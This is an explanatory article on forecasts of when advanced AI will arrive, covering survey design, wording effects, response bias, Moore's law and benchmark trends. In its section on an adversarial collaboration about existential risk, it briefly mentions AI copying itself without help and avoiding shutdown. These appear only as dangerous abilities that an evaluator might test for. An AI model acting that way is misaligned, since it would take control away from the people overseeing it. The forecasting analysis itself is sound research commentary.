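# Forecasts of AI timelines: why experts disagree, how accurate they have been, and how AI compares with computer hardware

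## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. It is usually a set of probabilities spread over many years. AI researchers, economists, company leaders and professional forecasters produce timelines by answering surveys, betting on prediction markets, extending trends or building mathematical models. Their dates differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites leaders of AI companies who expect human-level AI within one to four years. It also cites a survey of researchers with a median forecast of 2047 for human-level AI and 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

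Forecasts about computer hardware can be checked against far more outcomes than forecasts about AI, because engineers have tracked the number of components on a chip, and the cost of each, since the 1960s.

### The events that forecasters date

Forecast dates vary partly because the labels refer to different events. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, but a forecast needs a more precise definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,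 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

The research project AI Impacts uses the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) in a series of surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. "Every task" includes manual work. In the same survey, from late 2023, researchers expected it would take about 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home. A respondent could therefore consistently expect machines to master all desk work by 2030 but not reach HLMI until 2040 or later.

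Other studies define HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a lower bar for its new respondents, defining "human-level" machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, and the median answer was 2030. That 2030 and the researchers' 2047 are therefore forecasts of different events by different groups of people.

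*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect. *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could do that while lacking many human abilities. It could also match people at everything and go mostly unused for years, so the date of AGI does not determine the date of transformative AI. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers took the phrase to mean something much too small. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the world wars. Studies define the term more precisely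 in different ways, and one common definition is a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then products and workplaces adopt it; then it measurably affects productivity, employment or security. These stages can be far apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking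 at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Medians, intervals and calibration

Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the next step, which is to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The combined curve gives the probability that the milestone will be feasible by any given year.

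A forecast's median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The other 50% covers both later arrival and no arrival at all. An 80% interval runs from the year when the probability reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%. Suppose a forecaster gives 2030, 2040 and 2075 as the 10%, 50% and 90% years. The interval is 45 years wide, and 35 of those years fall after the median, because the event could be delayed by many decades but cannot happen before today. The single most likely year may then be well before the median. Arrival in 2031 would be nine years earlier than the median but still inside the interval.

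The conditions attached to a question also affect the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median answers were a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, someone who held all three views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which moves the median from 2050 to the late 2050s.

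A single outcome can rarely prove a probabilistic forecast wrong. Muehlhauser recalls that Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Its arrival in 2035 would not disprove that forecast. Nor would its failure to arrive by 2036, because the forecast allowed up to a 90% chance of that. A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance and another gave it 50%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the second by five to one. If it does not, the evidence favours the first by 1.8 to one.

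Judging a forecaster in isolation takes many outcomes. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if 80% intervals contain the truth about 80% of the time. But calibrated intervals can be so wide that they are almost useless to a planner. A worse problem for AGI is that the resolved cases needed to test calibration don't exist yet. Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented ones. Twenty forecasts about AI in the same year are also not twenty separate tests, because if progress speeds up, most of them will probably miss in the same direction.

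### Inputs, abilities and effects

Forecasts that can be checked sooner are about the inputs to AI progress, the scores AI systems achieve, or their effects on the economy.

The main physical input is *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chips and spending determine how much compute a developer can get. *Price-performance* links the two by measuring how much compute a dollar buys, for example in FLOP per dollar. Better methods are also an input. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of AI performance. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a training run uses four times the FLOP and methods that need a third as much compute, its effective compute is twelve times as large, slightly more than one *order of magnitude*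 (a factor of ten). Inputs are comparatively easy to count, but Sarma and colleagues call them a crude guide because the same input can yield different levels of ability.

Researchers measure AI ability with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Many benchmark scores are the percentage of correct answers. The evaluation organisation METR instead reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Evaluators pay skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and time them. They then run the AI on the same tasks, fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

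A two-hour time horizon therefore does not measure how long the AI itself works, and it does not mean that the AI has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, there were about a third that it solved on every attempt and about a third that it failed on every attempt, and its results on the rest were mixed. METR also stresses that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and need less background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job. In May 2026 it warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

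Effects include company revenue, employment, economic growth and, at the extreme, transformative AI. People who disagree about AI's future abilities can still reason similarly about its effects. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of responding staff at the AI company Anthropic, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Much of the gap between the groups therefore seems to come from how fast they expect AI's abilities to grow.

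### Moore's law and exponential growth

The best-known forecast in computing is *Moore's law*, which in its original sense predicts an input, the number of transistors (the main component) on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, the engineer Gordon Moore (1965) observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled each year. He expected that rate to hold for at least ten more years, with the number reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* account, Moore judged in 1975 that his projection had come true and lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

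Growth of this kind is *exponential*, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double, and small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the quantity over time. The most economical chip of 1965 held about 50 components. Doubling every year for ten years multiplies that by 1,024, giving about 51,000, which is close to Moore's figure. With a doubling every two years, the count would have reached only 1,600 by 1975. In general, a quantity that starts at Q and doubles every D years reaches Q × 2^(t/D) after t years.

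On an ordinary graph, the yearly doubling looks flat for most of the decade and then shoots up, because about half of the total rise comes in the final year. A *logarithmic scale* spaces its marks by equal ratios, so the step from 50 to 100 is as tall as the step from 25,000 to 50,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter and bends only when the growth rate changes.

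People also use "Moore's law" loosely to mean the falling cost of computing. In his article, Moore also forecast that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make, which amounts to the cost halving roughly every 18 months. In a passage that WikiChip reproduces, he estimated that by 1975 the cost per function had fallen several thousand-fold since the first integrated circuits. The original law can hold without transistors getting cheaper, as when a new chip has twice as many transistors but also costs twice as much.

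Some measures of AI ability have also grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year.

### Errors in level and errors in time

If a forecast puts a quantity at 100 in 2026 and it turns out to be 400, the error in level is a factor of four. If the quantity was doubling every year, it passed 100 in 2024, two years earlier than forecast. This two-year gap is the *timing error*, the number of years by which a level or an event arrives earlier or later than forecast. For steady growth, the timing error is the number of doublings between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by the doubling time. The same factor of four is a timing error of four years if the doubling time is two years, but only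 14 months if it is seven months. When a technology improves quickly, a modest timing error can therefore mean a huge error in level.

If a forecaster gets the growth rate wrong, the timing error depends on the level at which it is measured. One example is the writer Benjamin Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, so it passed 32% at least a year early. It reached 94% by September 2026, which Todd counts as more than three years early. By then, the forecast level for the end of 2026 was already 62 percentage points too low. A percentage score also has a ceiling, and once AI gets close to it, the error in level can hardly grow, however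 far ahead of schedule AI is. Part of Todd's mistake was to read the scores on a linear scale. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

A forecast's error can also be measured as a difference in pace. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted very rapid AI progress. Its forecasters graded the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as forecast, and later raised that to about 75%. At 65%, a year's worth of forecast change takes about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, about ten points below the forecast and a gain of only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted.

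Forecast errors tend to be larger when a trend is less steady. Analysts describe a trend by its *drift*, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the quantity, and its *volatility*, the standard deviation of those yearly changes. A technology that doubles every year has the same drift as one that quadruples in one year and stays flat the next, but the second is much more volatile, so a forecast of it for any particular year needs a wider interval. With a long enough series, analysts can measure forecast errors by running *backtests*, in which they pick a past date, make a forecast using only the data available then, and score it against what followed. Each new starting date adds a test, but neighbouring tests share most of their years, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

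## What surveys of experts say, and how wording changes the answers

AI researchers have been giving timelines in surveys since at least the early 1970s. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) mentions a 1973 survey in which most respondents put something like human-level machine intelligence 50 or more years away. Four decades later, the median respondent in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

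Those answers came from 170 people in 2012 and 2013. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of them were among the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), then a small subfield of AI. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates, so a sample with fewer people from those groups would probably have produced a later median.

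### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts sends its surveys to every author it can reach who recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey went to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2022. In 2023 it added four venues and contacted about 20,000 people, of whom 15% took part.

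The table shows the year by which each survey round's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of each milestone. HLMI, as defined above, covers every task. *Full automation of labour* means that unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
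| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 round. The date for full automation moved by 48 years over those 14 months. AI Impacts ran a fourth round with 1,580 respondents in 2024, so even those answers are now about two years old. The title of its write-up, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also includes the words "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

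Grace and colleagues report a wide range of individual forecasts in both 2022 and 2023, which a single average year does not show. Asked how much they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI, 46% of respondents said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". Individual views had not converged by 2023, and the estimate of the average view was more precise that year only because more people had answered.

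The combined forecast averages the respondents' probability curves, which can give odd results when they disagree. Suppose half of the respondents are certain that HLMI will arrive in the 2030s and the other half are certain it will arrive in the 2070s. The averaged curve reaches 50% at the end of 2039 and then stays flat for 30 years. Its median falls at the end of the first group's range and doesn't reflect when the second group expects HLMI. The survey's actual combined curve reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 10% could come from many people who each thought HLMI by 2027 was possible but unlikely, or from a minority who thought it was likely.

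Adamczewski tested how much the result depends on the method of combining experts' answers. Taking the median of the curves fitted to each person's answers, instead of the mean, changed the combined curve a great deal, but Adamczewski had very low confidence that this was an improvement. Fitting more flexible curves seemed a clear improvement but hardly changed the result.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

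AI Impacts tests the effects of wording in its surveys by randomly assigning respondents to one of the two forms of question described earlier. Half name years for given probabilities, and half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

In 2023, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among respondents who named years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the groups are very unlikely to have differed enough in their underlying opinions to explain the gap. This 17-year gap is also larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. If AI Impacts had used only one form, its headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057, depending on which form it chose.

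Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

One plausible explanation is that people without a firm view take the numbers in the question as a hint. Someone asked for the probability at 10, 20 and 50 years might write 10%, 30% and 60%, because it seems right for the probability to rise at a reasonable pace. Joining those points with straight lines puts the median 40 years away. The same person, asked directly when the probability will reach 50%, might well say in 20 years. Both answers feel moderate to that person, and the survey doesn't require them to agree.

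### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is much larger, and harder to defend. The researchers' combined forecast in 2023 put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and all three rounds in the table show a gap of more than 60 years. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems to follow that they can do every occupation too. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI.

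The two forecasts start out fairly close, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, but they are decades apart at higher probabilities. Many respondents therefore seem to have thought very late arrival much more likely when asked about occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may therefore have allowed for wars or other disasters only when answering the question about occupations.

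The questions also differed in what respondents were asked beforehand. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, which gave them a specific obstacle to keep in mind. The phrase "every task" includes that obstacle but is less likely to make respondents think of it.

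Another possibility is that respondents think of physical work when they read "occupations" and mental work when they read "tasks". Their suggestions for the last job to be automated give this only limited support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, whose work is partly physical, came third with 56.

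Respondents may also have read the occupation question as asking when employers would replace their workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but it is easy to forget. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their review, describing full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

None of these explanations has been tested separately, and several may be true at once. The researchers' other answers suggest that, more generally, people do not work out what one forecast implies for another. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet they expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2047. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by nearly six orders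 of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so few respondents could have noticed the conflict. In 2022, the headline date used only the HLMI answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged that this choice was biased, because the occupation question had produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. Adamczewski instead recommends pooling the answers to both questions and describing the result as a forecast of when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations". Pooling makes more sense if both questions are imperfect measures of the same belief than if respondents had two different events in mind.

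Most people quote the HLMI date, 2047, which is the earlier of the two. The later date, 2116, also comes from the researchers' answers, so citing only 2047 as their view needs a justification.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks the same people new questions about once a month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to continue until 2028. When the institute introduced the panel in 2025, LEAP had more than 300 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute collects written reasons along with the numbers, and it will be possible to check the answers to many of the questions within a few years.

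The April and May 2026 round asked about AGI as defined in the previous section, with the bar at the 90th-percentile professional. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up describes the event more strictly, as AI beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This difference could easily change forecasts by some years.

As before, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts' median date for a 25% chance was 2039. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 but, if so, a 50% chance by 2047.

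Including the 20% chance of no such agreement this century moves the experts' median forecast from 2050 to the late 2050s, as the previous section showed. The overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625), halfway between the 50th percentile, which falls in 2050, and the 75th, which falls in 2065.

This calculation is exact for one person who holds all of these views. It may be wrong for the panel, because the expert with the median probability need not be the expert with the median date. Take a panel of three:

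- Expert A gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, an even chance by 2050.
- Expert B gives it an 80% chance and an even chance by 2080.
- Expert C gives it a 50% chance and an even chance by 2035, because C thinks it will come soon or not at all.

The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's. But A's overall median is shortly after 2050, B's is after 2080, and C's probability of AGI does not reach 50% until the very end of the century. The middle date is B's, decades later than the date calculated from the panel's medians. The calculation is much more accurate if the people who are most confident of AGI also expect it soonest. That seems likely for most experts, though it can't be confirmed from the published medians.

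The similar dates from LEAP (2050) and the AI Impacts survey (2047) don't show that experts roughly agree, because LEAP's version of AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI. It leaves out manual work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and tolerates a much higher cost. A machine that met the HLMI definition would almost certainly qualify as AGI once a company sold it, so LEAP's date should be earlier. LEAP's experts also had two and a half more years of AI progress to consider, yet they gave a slightly later date. It is hard to tell why, because LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and the two surveys ask different questions under different conditions.

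### A predicted share and a probability

LEAP's first results led to a dispute about what one number meant. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

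One objection critics raised was that the question asked which scenario would be *closest* to reality. The world of 2030 could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two without matching its description.

The second objection was more serious. The question asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, so an answer of 23% is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who expects 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario might think it has almost no chance of getting the most votes. Two experts could also give the same answer with very different levels of confidence.

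The institute accepted both points and changed the text. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The data cannot support the original claim, because nobody asked the experts for probabilities.

The AGI question from 2026 avoids this mistake because experts estimate the probability that a majority will agree. But it still depends on the panel's opinion. An expert might believe that AI will meet the definition in 2040 but that colleagues will take another five years to accept this, or that they will accept it too early.

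### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to a sample of US adults. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The survey did not ask when AGI would arrive, and the closest question was whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

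The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today, so they disagree mostly about the next few years. On average, US workers said AI could cover 28% of their own working time by 2030, while staff said 75%. Sacher and colleagues also found that over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Some of that difference must come from the jobs people do. People at an AI company do a lot of programming and other computer work, while many American workers care for patients, drive or serve customers. A nurse and a programmer with identical views about AI should give different answers about their own work. That explanation does not apply to the question about a Nobel-level discovery, where both groups were predicting the same thing and still differed by 52 percentage points.

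Experience with AI may explain part of the rest. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. Staff may be right to expect more, because they have seen more of what the tools can do. They may also be generalising from the kind of work AI does best. The company's plans depend on rapid progress, so it presumably attracted people who already expected it.

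Some non-experts expect faster progress than experts do. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* included readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI. Their median date for HLMI, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI*, was 2039, which was far earlier than the experts' date. People who read about AI for pleasure are a very different group from a broad sample of US adults, so the two results show how much "non-experts" can vary, not that public opinion has reversed.

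### Who answers

The most common objection to the AI Impacts surveys is their response rate. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 round, one reader argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The same problem could affect the forecast dates, since someone who thinks HLMI is a century away has less reason to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about it.

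To address this, the organisers described the topic in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents (typically $50) and sent many reminders, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most the first three pages.

These figures rule out one kind of bias, in which people quit when they reach a question they dislike. They are much weaker evidence about the 85% who never took part. Those who responded could still be a biased sample, even though AI Impacts points out that 15% is normal for a survey of this size and that a similar survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%.

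Comparing respondents with non-respondents gives better evidence. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If more of them had responded, the combined date would have been earlier. The effect is probably small, because correcting the imbalance would move a simple average by less than a year even if half of the people invited had studied in Asia. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited.

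AI Impacts could compare respondents with non-respondents only on characteristics it could look up, such as gender and education, and not on their beliefs about AI. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction as the whole sample, 5%, which makes it unlikely that enthusiasts created the result on risk. This is weaker evidence about the dates, since people who agree about a danger can still disagree about when it will arrive.

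Where an expert works may matter more than any of these characteristics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. LEAP's early rounds seem to contradict this, because only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

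The two findings may be compatible. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so a distinct view among them could easily disappear in the industry average. Anthropic's survey suggests that such a view exists in at least one company, but 25 interviews are too few to estimate the size of the difference. LEAP's result does show that someone's broad profession is a poor predictor of their forecast. Within the panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

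### New evidence or new respondents

A survey's median can move because respondents changed their minds or because different people answered. Mostly different people answer each AI Impacts survey, so AI Impacts cannot track how individuals' views change.

There are still good reasons to think that opinion really shifted between 2022 and 2023. The wording was almost identical, and the four added venues did not appear to affect the answers notably. Even the respondents who saw fixed years, which led them to give later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, which gave researchers a reason to reconsider. But those releases could also have made researchers with short timelines more likely to respond, and the survey results can't distinguish that from a change of mind.

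The size of the shift is harder to explain. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about narrower tasks, most of which researchers expected AI to manage within about ten years. On average, those dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents made small changes to the forecasts closest to their own knowledge and very large changes to the most distant ones. These changes may be consistent, because a modest change in the expected rate of progress can shift a distant date by many years. But the pattern also fits the evidence from the wording experiments that researchers do not have firm views about long-range dates.

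*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that a 2019 survey questioned a small group of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant and, with so few people, might have been noise. A different sample of researchers in 2019 gave 2060 for a somewhat easier milestone.

LEAP can follow more people over time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages cover the same people both times, new respondents cannot explain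 the rise.

However, about 74% of them stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. More than a quarter of the original experts and superforecasters are also missing from the comparison. LEAP first collected detailed AGI dates in 2026, so it will take at least one more round to tell whether its experts are bringing those dates forward.

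## What the disagreement turns on

Surveys show how far apart experts are, but reveal little about why. Some of the spread reflects each expert's own uncertainty rather than disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and differences between experts for the other half. An expert with a median of 2040 and another with a median of 2060 may each think the other's date quite possible. The reasons for the remaining differences are clearest when people have to defend their forecasts to someone who rejects them.

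### Eight weeks of argument about risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. It examined the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. This question bears on timelines only indirectly, since someone could expect AGI in 2030 and also expect it to be safe.

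The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The "concerned" group consisted of domain experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

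The two groups' views hardly converged. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the lack of convergence, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would most change their views of the risk. Most of these could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

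A good question may do little to close a gap, partly because the answer can move both sides in the same direction. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 22% if METR found these abilities and 18% if it did not, while a sceptic might say 0.5% and 0.03%. A gap of about 20 points would grow to 21.5 if METR found them and shrink to about 18 if it did not.

The groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' top cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes, though people often argue about them.

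Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Any disagreement about when this century capable AI would arrive could explain only a small part of that 405-year difference, so most of it must be about what happens afterwards. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The institute left the full explanation to further research.

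### From benchmark scores to real work

The typical expert expects AI to succeed at long software tasks well before AGI arrives. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, and expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. The median superforecaster's dates were 2028 and 2047. Both groups presumably allow those roughly 20 years for everything that a software benchmark doesn't measure.

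It may leave out *agency*, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in an unpredictable setting. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett drew different conclusions from the same uneven record of progress. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil thought agency was a much harder problem than specialised skills and expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15.

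The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that benchmark gains carry over poorly to most jobs, but makes a newer argument for early dates. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he moved his forecast earlier. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027.

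He was persuaded in large part by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. A year earlier, the median expert in the study by Karger and colleagues had given only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040.

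Toby Ord, whose essay Patel quotes, objects that AI is automating proof, and that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research doesn't need much of that. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work and can use any that make training more efficient, even if nobody can explain why.

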